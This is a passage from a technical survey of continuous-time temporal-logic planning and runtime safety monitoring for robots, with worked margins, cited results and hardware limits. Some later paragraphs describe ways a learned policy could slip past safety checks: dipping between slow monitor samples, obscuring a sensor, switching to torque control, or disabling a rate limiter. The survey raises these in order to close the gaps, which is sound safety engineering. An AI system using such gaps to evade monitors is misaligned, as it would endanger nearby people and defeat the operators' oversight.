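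In continuous time, an "always" formula imposes a constraint at each of infinitely many instants, but an optimiser can handle only finitely many. Most STL planners therefore choose a grid of times, treat the states at those times as unknowns and apply the sampled reading. A common encoding gives each predicate a variable z at each grid point, which is 1 if the predicate is true and 0 if it is false. Two inequalities link z to h:

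h ≤ Mz and −h ≤ M(1 − z),

where M is a number larger than h can ever be in size. "Always" requires every z in the window to be 1, and "eventually" requires at least one. The result is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. In the worst case, the solving time grows exponentially with the number of these variables, which is a reason to keep the grid coarse.

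A coarse grid is unsafe for "always". In one example from Uzun and Açıkmeşe, a vehicle has 7 s to get past two forbidden regions, and the grid has six points, 1.4 s apart. At its top speed of 6 m/s, the vehicle could travel 8.4 m between two points, but each region is 3 m long in the direction of travel. A planner that constrained only the grid points could therefore send the vehicle straight through a forbidden region.

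The same grid is needlessly strict for "eventually". Another of their examples has seven points, 2 s apart, and the vehicle must visit three regions, each 1 m across. Crossing a region at 5 m/s takes 0.2 s and satisfies the formula, but a planner that checks only grid points doesn't count the visit unless a point falls within those 0.2 s. The planner may have to slow the vehicle down or reject a good route.

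### Barrier conditions that cover each hold

*Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Control Barrier Functions* (Yang, Belta and Tron) keeps the mixed-integer program and adds constraints for the time between control updates. It considers linear systems, ẋ = Ax + Bu, with linear predicates. Under a zero-order hold, the motion of such a system has an exact formula, so the barrier condition becomes a sum of terms c·e^(λt)·t^j, where each c depends linearly on the state and command at the update. The planner calculates the lowest value of each term during the hold and requires their sum, plus a constant, to be at least zero. This takes finitely many linear constraints per hold.

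The guarantee is conservative because the terms may reach their lowest values at different moments. For example, the tool's head-on dip is h = 0.03 − 2s + 20s². Over 100 ms, −2s is lowest at the end, at −0.2, and 20s² is lowest at the start, at 0. Bounding the terms separately therefore allows for a drop of 0.2 m, but h drops by only 0.05 m. The paper's proof that splitting the sum loses nothing relies on changing the balance between the terms from moment to moment, but the planner has to fix that balance for the whole hold.

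One entry in the paper's table of lowest values is also unsafe as printed. For a negative term that grows exponentially, the table gives the value at the start of the hold, but the lowest value comes at the end. This does not affect the paper's examples, which use double integrators (systems whose command is an acceleration) and so have no such terms.

In one of these examples, a vehicle moves in a plane and updates its command ten times in one second. It must visit two regions in turn, and its two coordinates must never both be negative. With constraints only at the sample times, the planner took 0.063 s and produced a path that obeyed this rule at every sample but broke it in between. With the barrier constraints, it took 0.12 s and produced a path that obeyed the rule throughout. The planner must choose one coordinate to keep nonnegative during each hold, so it cannot switch to the other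 partway through.

Yang and colleagues also handle time windows that begin between updates. If a rule starts at 0.63 s and the commands change every 0.2 s, the planner adds a grid point at 0.63 s and requires the command there to equal the one issued at 0.6 s. This example took 0.042 s to solve.

That planner still evaluates "eventually" only at grid points. In a follow-up, Yang, Belta and Tron (2020), in *Non-uniform Sampled Motion Planning for Continuous-time STL*, use a lower bound on the predicate function itself. If the second derivative of h is never more than L in size, then after an update at t_k

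h(t) ≥ h(t_k) + (t − t_k)ḣ(t_k) − L(t − t_k)²/2.

If the right-hand side reaches zero within the window, h must be at least zero at that moment, even if no update occurs then. This bound is also conservative, because it assumes the worst-case acceleration throughout.

The follow-up also lets the planner choose when to update. The planner starts with updates only at the endpoints of the formula's time windows. If the solver finds no solution, the planner adds an update between each neighbouring pair and tries again, up to a preset limit. One task required a position of at least 3 within the first second and of −2 or less at some time between 2 and 4.5 s. Four time points were enough, and the solver took 0.026 s.

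### Waypoints with a known deviation

Another approach is to plan a few waypoints and limit how far the robot can stray between them. *Fly-by-Logic*, by Yash Vardhan Pant and colleagues (2018), does this for fleets of drones. According to Uzun and Açıkmeşe, it requires the waypoints to satisfy a stricter formula and relies on lower-level controllers to follow the path. The stricter formula serves the same purpose as the strengthened intervals and margins of Fainekos and Pappas.

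Joining the waypoints with splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces, makes the deviation predictable. Suppose the tool starts at rest at waypoint p₀ and comes to rest at p₁, following

p(τ) = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀)(10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵),

where τ runs from 0 to 1. The last factor rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the tool follows the straight line between the waypoints and is never further than half its length from the nearer one. If the waypoints are at most 0.2 m apart, a margin of 0.1 m at each is enough for the plain prohibition.

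This guarantee is conservative because it requires the full margin even where the path leads away from the person. It also depends on how accurately the robot follows the spline.

### Control points that enclose the curve

A Bézier curve is a polynomial curve whose shape depends on a few control points. With three of them it is

B(τ) = (1 − τ)²c₀ + 2τ(1 − τ)c₁ + τ²c₂.

The three weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so every point on the curve is a weighted average of the control points and lies within the smallest convex region that contains them. If the boundary of the forbidden region is a straight line and all three control points are on the allowed side, the whole curve is too. Checking three inequalities, one for each control point, is therefore enough to rule out a violation at every instant.

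When the tool moves directly towards or away from the person, the curve can represent h itself. Suppose the tool again approaches at 2 m/s and brakes at 40 m/s² for 100 ms, returning to its starting distance. The planner can describe this motion as one segment or as two split at the midpoint.

| h at the start | Control values, one segment | Control values, two segments | True minimum of h |
|---|---|---|---|
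| 0.03 m | 0.03, −0.07, 0.03 | 0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.02, 0.03 | −0.02 m |
| 0.06 m | 0.06, −0.04, 0.06 | 0.06, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.06 | 0.01 m |
| 0.10 m | 0.10, 0, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.05 m |

When the tool starts from 0.06 m, it never violates the prohibition, but a planner that used a single segment would reject the motion because one control value is negative. A planner that used two segments would accept the motion, and in this example the lowest control value equals the true minimum. Shorter segments make the test less conservative but add constraints.

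The space outside an obstacle is not convex, so a curve with control points on opposite sides of the obstacle could pass through it. The planner therefore has to choose one face of the obstacle for each segment and keep all the segment's control points beyond that face. This choice again makes the problem mixed-integer.

*Continuous-Time Control Synthesis for Multiple Quadrotors under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yuan and Liu, 2025) uses Bézier curves as reference paths and proves a bound on the tracking error, since real quadrotors do not follow such paths exactly. For the simulated 4.34 kg quadrotor, the bound peaks at 0.61 m and then decays exponentially. At each moment, the reference path must satisfy the formula with a margin equal to the current bound plus 0.2 m for the vehicle's size.

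The bound applies only if the quadrotor starts close enough to the reference position, speed and orientation. Of 5,000 random starting states, 32% met these conditions. Looser conditions admitted 52% but raised the peak error to 0.69 m, while stricter conditions reduced it to 0.37 m but admitted only 12%.

Within each segment, the planner applies the margin at both ends and keeps every other control point close to one of them. Along one axis, it allows 3aΔ²/8 for the curve between the ends, where a is the acceleration limit and Δ is the length of the segment. This is three times the largest possible dip, aΔ²/8, so the guarantee is again conservative.

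Yuan and Liu measured how planning time grows with the number of robots on a task where every robot must avoid one obstacle and reach one target. With the new encoding, planning took 0.16 s for two robots, 8.79 s for four and 54.42 s for six on an eight-core Apple M1 computer. An earlier encoding took 0.91, 27.20 and 171.98 s. The new encoding is faster because it reuses intermediate results where time windows overlap, but the number of collision constraints still grows with the square of the number of robots.

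The proof does not cover collisions between the robots in flight. The planner keeps the reference paths at least 0.2 m apart, but each robot may be up to 0.61 m from its own path. In simulations of three other tasks, checks every 0.2 s never found two robots closer than 0.46 m. However, the speed limit of 3 m/s along each axis would let two robots close a gap of 1.2 m between checks.

### Formulas evaluated on the integrator's substeps

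The planners by Yang and colleagues and by Yuan and Liu need straight boundaries. Gradient-based optimisers can handle curved boundaries and nonlinear dynamics, but they usually enforce the formula only at a few nodes. Between nodes, they already integrate the equations of motion in smaller steps. In April 2026, Uzun and Açıkmeşe proposed evaluating the formula at those substeps as well, in *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*.

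They also replace the minimum in "always", which depends only on the worst sample and so gives the optimiser little guidance about the others. For n values y₁ to yₙ, they use

√((cⁿ + ∏ max(0, yᵢ)²)^(1/n)) − √(c + (1/n) Σ min(0, yᵢ)²),

where c is a small positive constant. If every value is positive, the first root is greater than √c and the second equals it, so the result is positive. If any value is negative, the product is zero, the first root equals √c and the second is greater, so the result is negative. The sign always agrees with that of the minimum, unlike the average that Lindemann and Dimarogonas use. Every violation affects the gradient, and larger ones have more influence.

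In their example, a quadrotor must stay below 5 m/s until it reaches a charging station and below 10 m/s throughout. The flight lasts 10.8 s and has five nodes, with ten substeps between consecutive nodes. The optimiser took ten iterations and about 16 ms on a laptop, almost all of it spent solving the simplified problem in each iteration. Evaluating the formula more densely allows a coarser grid of nodes, which keeps these problems small.

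Uzun and Açıkmeşe describe the result as exact on the numerical trajectory. The guarantee therefore applies only at the 41 grid points, which are 0.27 s apart. At 10 m/s, the quadrotor could travel 2.7 m between consecutive points.

A planner could close this gap by keeping a margin around obstacles as large as the quadrotor's maximum distance from the straight line between neighbouring points. The thrust command changes linearly from node to node, so if its magnitude is within the limit at the nodes, it is also within the limit between them. The limit is 1.75 times the quadrotor's weight, so the quadrotor's acceleration is at most 2.75 times that of gravity. By the formula aΔ²/8, it then stays within 24 cm of the straight line.

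### Violation as an extra state

Evaluating a formula at every substep means storing those states and their derivatives. In their June 2026 paper, Uzun and Açıkmeşe avoid this by making the violation part of the system's state. For "always" over an interval of length T, they add a state ξ that starts at zero and changes at the rate

ξ̇ = min(0, h)²/T.

The state variable ξ grows whenever h is negative and never shrinks. If h is continuous, ξ is zero at the end exactly when there was no violation, so a single condition on the final state rules out violations at every instant. The optimiser computes ξ in the same way as position or velocity.

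The full construction has a further state, η, which measures how comfortably the trajectory satisfies the formula. It starts at 1 and changes at the rate

η̇ = (η/T) log(max(0, h)² + ε).

At the end, η is a geometric mean of max(0, h)² + ε over the interval. The robustness value is √(c + η) − √(c + ξ). For "eventually", ξ accumulates max(0, h)² instead, so it grows while the robot is in the target region. η is then the geometric mean of min(0, h)² + ε, and the robustness value is √(c + ξ) − √(c + η), which is positive if ξ is greater than η.

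The regularisation parameter ε is a small positive number that keeps the logarithm finite, but it can hide a violation of "always". If ε were zero, any illegal stretch would reduce η to zero and make the robustness negative. With a positive ε, a short illegal stretch barely changes η. Suppose h is 0.5 m for almost the whole 10 seconds, but the tool dips 2 cm inside the limit once, for 63 ms. With ε = 10⁻⁶, η ends at about 0.2 and ξ at about 10⁻⁶, so the robustness is clearly positive. It would become negative only with an ε below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which ordinary floating-point numbers cannot represent.

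Uzun and Açıkmeşe acknowledge that the construction is not exact. For "always", they recommend adding a small buffer to h and giving ξ more weight, or in the limit removing η. Their examples use only accumulated violation for "always". For "eventually", the error from ε is conservative, because it can lead to rejecting a trajectory that reaches the target but not to accepting one that never does.

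Without η, the guarantee for "always" is exact in the equations but not in the computation. Squaring h makes small violations much smaller, so a solver that accepted any final ξ below 10⁻⁶ would pass a single dip of 1.7 cm. The integrator also evaluates h at finitely many instants, so it can miss a short violation. The buffer in h has to cover both errors, and the motion bounds from earlier sections can help determine its size.

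The paper's largest example is a simulated quadrotor that must pass through two moving target regions and then through moving gaps in three barriers. It has 12 ordinary state variables, and the method adds 12 more: a clock, one state for the limits on speed, thrust and similar quantities, six for the barriers and four for the targets. The trajectory has 32 nodes. Checking only at the nodes would be risky, because the quadrotor can fly at up to 20 m/s and could cross a 1 m thick barrier between two nodes.

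The optimiser also chose the order of the targets and the flight time, which fell from an initial guess of 10 s to 7.325 s. The quadrotor reached the targets at 2.26 and 3.11 s and went through the gaps at 3.79, 4.98 and 6.38 s. The paper reports that the trajectory satisfied every requirement throughout the flight, but gives no computing times.

### Checking what a learned policy proposes

These papers test planners rather than learned policies, but their methods can apply to a policy that outputs a short trajectory, such as an action chunk. With a model of how the robot follows the chunk's targets, software can check the whole segment before the robot executes it. It can also replace an illegal segment with the closest legal one, which is called projection. For a Bézier segment and a fixed straight boundary, this projection is a small optimisation problem with one linear inequality per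 control point.

The projection must preserve the robot's current position and velocity. In the dip that starts at 0.03 m, raising the middle control value from −0.07 to 0 would make the segment legal, but it would require the tool to start at 0.6 m/s instead of its actual 2 m/s. No legal segment starts at 2 m/s, so the check happens too late to prevent a violation. Every approved segment must therefore end in a state from which a backup controller, such as full braking, can still take over safely.

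A policy that outputs single actions provides no such segment. At 50 Hz, each command determines only the next 20 ms of motion, but the tool needs 50 ms to stop from full speed. The tool's motion after the first 20 ms depends on observations the policy has not yet received. Simulating the policy further ahead gives a prediction, but the policy may act differently when the real observations arrive. Such a policy needs a filter like those in the previous section.

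Software can check a prohibition one chunk at a time, but checking a 1-second chunk cannot establish that the robot will reach a target within 10 seconds. A planner would have to track the remaining time and make sure that each chunk leaves the robot able to reach the target in time. The check must also finish before the current chunk ends. A 16 ms calculation would easily meet that limit, but the 54 s that Yuan and Liu's planner took for six robots would not.

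If the policy trains with the check in place and the software tests the formula only at substeps, training can still favour violations between them. A test on control points leaves no unchecked gaps between substeps, provided the margin covers the robot's tracking error.

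## What the guarantee costs and how the cost can be reduced

A margin also rules out some legal motion. Suppose the robot arm has to work on a part 0.6 m from the person. The task is legal, but h is only 0.1 m when the tool is at the part, so a monitor that requires h to exceed 0.1 m rejects the task. To reduce the margin, an engineer needs more samples or a tighter limit on the motion between them.

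### Margin against sampling rate

The table compares the general theorem's margin LΔ, the half-step margin LΔ/2 for a plain prohibition, and the margin aΔ²/8 from the acceleration limit.

| Sampling rate | LΔ | LΔ/2 | aΔ²/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | 20 cm | 10 cm | 5 cm |
| 20 Hz | 10 cm | 5 cm | 1.25 cm |
| 40 Hz | 5 cm | 2.5 cm | 0.31 cm |
| 80 Hz | 2.5 cm | 1.25 cm | 0.08 cm |
| Rate that allows the task | above 20 Hz | above 10 Hz | 10 Hz is enough |

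At exactly 10 Hz, the half-step margin uses up the whole 0.1 m, so the smallest measurement error could make the check fail. Doubling the sampling rate halves LΔ and LΔ/2 and divides aΔ²/8 by four. Going from 10 to 20 Hz takes 5 cm off the half-step margin, but going from 40 to 80 Hz takes off only 1.25 cm.

L matters as much as the sampling rate, so an engineer should set it to the speed limit that the machine enforces. Franka Robotics' *Datasheet Franka Research 3* (2026) gives a top tool speed of 2 m/s for a seven-joint research arm, the same as in the example. However, under Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits*, outside software can command up to 3 m/s on this arm. At that speed, the half-step margin at 10 Hz is 15 cm, and the workpiece requires a rate above 15 Hz.

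### False alarms and uncertain clocks

If the monitor samples at 10 Hz and uses the general theorem's margin, every sample at the workpiece raises an alert, even though the tool is doing nothing wrong. In *Offline and online energy-efficient monitoring of scattered uncertain logs*, Ghosh and André (2022) report a similar false alarm in a simulated anaesthesia system that must keep drug concentrations within set limits. Their monitor, like Waga and colleagues', uses a rough model of the system to fill the gaps between samples. Given 115 randomly timed samples from a safe run of 2,000 time steps, it stopped at the 35th and wrongly reported a possible violation.

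Uncertain timestamps have a similar effect. In another of their tests, an aircraft circles an object and sends its position over a slow network. With samples at about 7% of the time steps, the monitor could prove the flight safe when the timestamps were uncertain by up to 6 steps, but raised a false alarm when they were uncertain by up to 8. If each of the tool's timestamps can be wrong by 5 ms in either direction, neighbouring samples may be 10 ms further apart than they appear, which adds 1 cm to the half-step margin.

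Separate clocks for the tool and the person cause a further error. Suppose the tool can move at 2 m/s, the person can walk at 1.5 m/s, and each clock can be wrong by 10 ms. When the monitor combines two positions with the same timestamp, the tool may be 2 cm from its recorded position and the person 1.5 cm from theirs, so the calculated distance between them may be wrong by 3.5 cm.

Koll and Abbas (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock*, consider every alignment of the devices' clocks that a known error bound allows. They count a formula as satisfied if at least one alignment satisfies it. For a prohibition, a cautious user would therefore monitor the violation, such as "eventually, the tool and the person are both in the shared area". If no alignment makes this true, the rule held. Their method can express a rule about a shared area, but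 not one about the distance between two moving things, because each predicate compares one device's signal with a constant.

### Planning and computing time

More time steps give a planner a larger optimisation problem. In the usual mixed-integer encoding, the number of binary variables grows in proportion to the number of steps (*Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification*, 2017). Kurtz and Lin (2022) reduce this number in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*. Their encoding needs no binary variables for "and" or "always", and only about log₂(N + 1) for a choice among N options.

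| Task | Steps | Usual encoding | New encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit one of two targets, then a goal | 25 | 0.66 s | 0.58 s |
| | 50 | 749 s | 13.3 s |
| Pass four obstacles to reach a goal | 25 | 2.27 s | 5.92 s |
| | 50 | 169 s | 158 s |
| Visit one target from each of five pairs | 25 | 3.36 s | 16.8 s |
| | 50 | over 7,500 s | 2,666 s |
| Collect keys to open doors | 25 | 8.46 s | 8.75 s |
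| | 50 | over 7,500 s | 1,392 s |

Kurtz and Lin doubled the length of each task rather than halving the time step, but either change roughly doubles the number of variables. Their encoding helps least on the task with four obstacles, which consists mostly of prohibitions. Choosing a side of an obstacle takes three yes-or-no variables at each step, and these choices account for 612 of the problem's 619 such variables at 50 steps. A finer grid therefore takes a lot of computation for prohibitions, which are the rules that most need it.

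Planners can avoid these variables by giving up some legal trajectories. *Continuous-time control synthesis under nested signal temporal logic specifications* (Yu, Tan and Dimarogonas, 2023) uses control barrier functions after replacing "φ until ψ" with a stricter formula that requires φ until the end of the time window. Under this formula, Uzun and Açıkmeşe's quadrotor would have to stay below 5 m/s for the rest of the window even if it reached the charging station early.

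Computing and communication delays also reduce the space the tool can safely use. If a shield needs 10 ms to act on a distance reading, the tool can move 2 cm before it responds. According to Franka Robotics, external software exchanges data with the arm 1,000 times a second and has roughly 300 microseconds per cycle for its calculations. If commands go missing, the arm continues with constant acceleration and stops only after 20 missed cycles. A filter on the external computer therefore has to allow for 20 ms of uncorrected motion, even though its nominal period is 1 ms.

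### Learning with short time steps

Faster control can also make a policy harder to train. *ACERAC* (2021) notes that common reinforcement learning benchmarks run at 20 to 60 Hz, while real robots often run at 200 to 500 Hz. A 10-second episode contains 500 decisions at 50 Hz and 10,000 at 1,000 Hz. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) explains that as the time step shrinks, the effect of one action on the total reward shrinks in proportion, and errors can build up over more steps. It looks for conditions under which learning guarantees do not get worse with smaller steps.

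This difficulty is most severe for algorithms that estimate the value of each action. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) found, in theory and in experiments, that one such family fails to learn with small time steps, and developed a more robust version. Very long steps are not ideal either. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a trade-off in which faster control allows better policies but needs more data to find them. *Managing Temporal Resolution in Continuous Value Estimation* (2022) derives the best step size for estimating a policy's value from a fixed amount of data.

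These drawbacks come from making decisions more often, which isn't necessary for checking the trajectory more often. For example, applying a penalty at every physics step, as in the test suggested earlier, doesn't change the number of decisions.

### Finding where another sample is needed

A fixed margin requires the same clearance at every sample, even where neighbouring samples rule out a breach. The Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm, a method for finding the minimum of a function, can identify the gaps that need another sample. *Derivative-Free Global Optimization Algorithms* (2019) explains the version for one variable. Since h cannot change faster than L, each sample gives a lower bound that slopes downwards on both sides of it. Between two samples h₁ and h₂, taken Δ apart, the two slopes meet at

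(h₁ + h₂)/2 − LΔ/2,

which is the lowest value h could have reached. They meet Δ/2 + (h₁ − h₂)/(2L) after the first sample. The prohibition holds throughout the gap if the average of the two samples is at least LΔ/2, so a high sample can make up for a low neighbour.

Suppose h is 0.10 m at one sample and 0.06 m at the next, 100 ms later. The average is 0.08 m and LΔ/2 is 0.10 m, so 60 ms after the first sample, h could have been as low as −0.02 m. The software should therefore evaluate h at 60 ms. If h is 0.07 m there, the same formula gives a lowest possible value of 0.025 m in both shorter gaps, and the interval is safe.

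A value of at least 0.02 m at 60 ms would be enough, while a negative value would prove a violation. For values in between, the software would have to divide the interval again. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (2020) also covers measurements with a known maximum error. If all three readings can be wrong by up to 5 mm, the value needed at 60 ms rises to 0.03 m.

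The acceleration limit can make the extra sample unnecessary. *Cumulative Regret Analysis of the Piyavskii--Shubert Algorithm and Its Variants* (2021) mentions work by Brent on functions with a bounded second derivative, for which the lower bound is a parabola instead of two straight lines. In this example, the parabola's lowest point is 0.028 m, so the two original samples are enough to prove the interval is safe.

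The method must be able to evaluate h at a chosen time, using a simulator, a planned trajectory or a detailed log, for example. A live monitor cannot go back for another reading. The method also needs many samples when the tool stays close to the limit. At a constant h of 1 cm, the speed bound requires a sample every 10 ms. A policy cannot avoid detection by timing its motion, because the bound covers every motion within the assumed speed limit.

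### Sampling only when a breach is possible

A live monitor can use the same bound to decide when to take its next sample, which is called self-triggered monitoring. If the current clearance is h, the tool cannot break the rule for at least h/L seconds. The monitor can wait 250 ms before its next sample when h is 0.5 m, 50 ms at the workpiece, and 10 ms when h is 2 cm.

If the tool is also known to be at rest at the workpiece, the acceleration limit extends the monitor's wait to 75 ms. A shield has to act sooner, because the tool needs time to stop. If the tool accelerates towards the person at 40 m/s², the shield must begin full braking within 50 ms.

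Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Sleep When Everything Looks Fine*, apply this idea to STL formulas. Their monitor uses a model to predict all the states the system could reach. It takes a sample before any of these states would make the formula impossible to satisfy, or when it would otherwise lose track of which parts of the task are complete. It also raises an alarm as soon as a violation becomes unavoidable, rather than when it happens. In a simulated spacecraft docking, the monitor took 16 samples instead of 40.

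The online version of Ghosh and André's monitor proved the anaesthesia run safe with 84 samples, fewer than the 115 that had led to the false alarm. It took most of its samples when the drug concentration was near the limit. Using fewer samples required more computing. The analysis took 108 seconds for 2,000 steps, or 54 ms per step, which would be fast enough for a 10 Hz monitor but not for a 50 Hz one.

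Both methods guarantee the result only at discrete time steps. Wang and colleagues' spacecraft model has steps of half a minute and allows speeds of up to 10 m a minute along each axis, so the spacecraft could move up to 5 m along each axis in one step. An engineer would have to add a margin for this motion to rule out a brief collision between time steps.

A policy cannot exploit the longer waits between samples if the model includes every command the policy could issue and the calculation covers continuous time. A simpler rule may be exploitable. Suppose the monitor samples at 100 Hz when the tool is within 0.53 m of the person and at 10 Hz otherwise. The tool could be 0.54 m away at two consecutive slow samples and come within 0.49 m between them. The fast-sampling zone therefore has to extend far enough from the person to cover all the motion possible between slow samples.

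Self-triggering can also reduce how often a controller updates, as in *Self-triggered Control for Safety Critical Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (Yang, Tron and Belta, 2019). *TARC* also reduces updates, but it learns when to update from the task reward. On a four-legged robot, it lowered the control rate to 16.7 Hz while the robot stood still and raised it to 50 Hz when someone pushed the robot. It cut policy evaluations by 64% without losing task performance.

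The longer holds would be a problem near the person. At 16.7 Hz, each command lasts 60 ms instead of 20 ms, and Breeden and colleagues' second-derivative margin closes off a strip of 14.4 cm instead of 1.6 cm. A filter designed for 60 ms holds would therefore prevent the tool from working at the workpiece. Since the policy outputs the duration together with the action, a filter could shorten the hold when the tool is close to the person.

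### Reacting to events

An event-triggered controller updates its command when a continuously monitored condition is met, rather than on a schedule. For example, it might issue a new command whenever the old one differs too much from the one it would now compute. In *Event-triggered Feedback Control for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2020), the designer can choose how large a difference to allow, but allowing a larger difference can lead to larger commands.

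Event-triggered control can require updates faster than any hardware can deliver them. Taylor, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Event Triggered Control via Input-to-State Safe Barrier Functions*, give an example in which applying a stabilisation method directly to safety leaves no minimum time between events. They propose a different design that guarantees a minimum.

The guarantee also depends on what detects the event. An analogue circuit can compare a voltage with a threshold continuously, but software that checks every 10 ms can miss an event between checks. *Event-Based Signal Temporal Logic Synthesis for Single and Multi-Robot Tasks* (Gundana and Kress-Gazit, 2020) avoids this problem by assuming that external events, such as alarms, last longer than one sampling period. A latch, a circuit that stays on after a brief signal until it is reset, can make that assumption true.

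### Recording the lowest value between readings

A sensor can similarly store the lowest distance since its last report. If it measures 1,000 times a second but reports 10 times a second, each report covers 100 measurements, and the half-step margin falls from 10 cm to 1 mm without more messages. The sensor would still detect a policy that dips between two reports, unless the dip fell between measurements, which the 1 mm margin covers. A policy could still defeat the sensor by moving something in front of it.

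The stored minimum is more sensitive to noise than a single measurement, which can cause false alarms. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 mm, the lowest of 100 measurements of a constant distance will be about 5 mm too low on average. The report also doesn't include the time of the minimum, so if a prohibition begins between two reports, the monitor cannot determine whether the minimum occurred before or after the prohibition began. For a formula that tolerates short breaches, the sensor would also have to record how long they last.

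### Limits on speed and on changes of command

Lowering the tool's top speed reduces L, and so reduces LΔ and LΔ/2 just as faster sampling does. With a limit just below 1 m/s, the task is possible at 10 Hz even under the general theorem. But a 1 m move from rest to rest then takes 1.03 s instead of 0.55 s. Applying the lower limit only near the person would reduce this delay.

Franka's arm limits its joint speeds in a similar way. The permitted speed falls as a joint approaches the end of its range, according to a formula based on braking distance. The equivalent rule for the tool would be v ≤ √(2ah), where v is its speed towards the person and a is its maximum deceleration. At the workpiece this gives a limit of 2.8 m/s, so the rule would not slow the tool there.

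A lower acceleration limit reduces the margin between samples but increases the stopping distance, so a limit that suits a monitor may be a poor choice for a shield. Franka's interface limits commanded tool acceleration to 9 m/s². At 10 Hz, this limit would reduce aΔ²/8 from 5 cm to 1.1 cm, but stopping from 2 m/s would take 22 cm instead of 5 cm, and the braking rule would limit the approach speed at the workpiece to 1.3 m/s.

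When a policy commands positions or speeds, Franka's controller stops the motion if the commands exceed the limits on speed, acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). For torque commands, the specification lists only a limit on how fast the torque may change. A policy that could switch to torque control would therefore not be subject to the limit on tool acceleration.

Franka's software also has a rate limiter, which reduces excessive changes of command instead of stopping the arm. The calling program can turn it off, so the protection depends on keeping this setting out of the policy's control. The limiter is on by default according to Franka's older documentation, but off by default in a newer version according to ROS's reference page *Class Robot*. Franka warns that limiting an abrupt signal can make the robot unstable, so a policy should train with the limiter in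 place.

### Who bears the cost

A better sensor or a faster monitor costs the robot's owner money and takes computing time, but it doesn't slow the tool. The resulting guarantee depends on the machine's motion and the sampling times, so it still holds after the policy is retrained, but it would have to be recalculated for a new motor or a higher speed setting. A speed limit in the motor drive also still works after retraining, but it slows every task that needs fast motion.

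Restrictions applied only during training are less reliable. A penalty for abrupt actions may make the policy smoother, but it doesn't set a maximum speed or acceleration, and further training with a different reward can undo its effect. A network architecture with a fixed Lipschitz constant keeps that constant after retraining, but the constant doesn't limit the tool's speed.

If the policy trains against the monitor, an unnecessarily large margin also restricts what the policy can learn. If every alert ends the training episode and the monitor uses the general theorem's margin at 10 Hz, each attempt to work at the workpiece would trigger an alert, and the policy would learn to stay away from it. Raising the monitor's rate above 20 Hz would let the policy learn the task at full speed.
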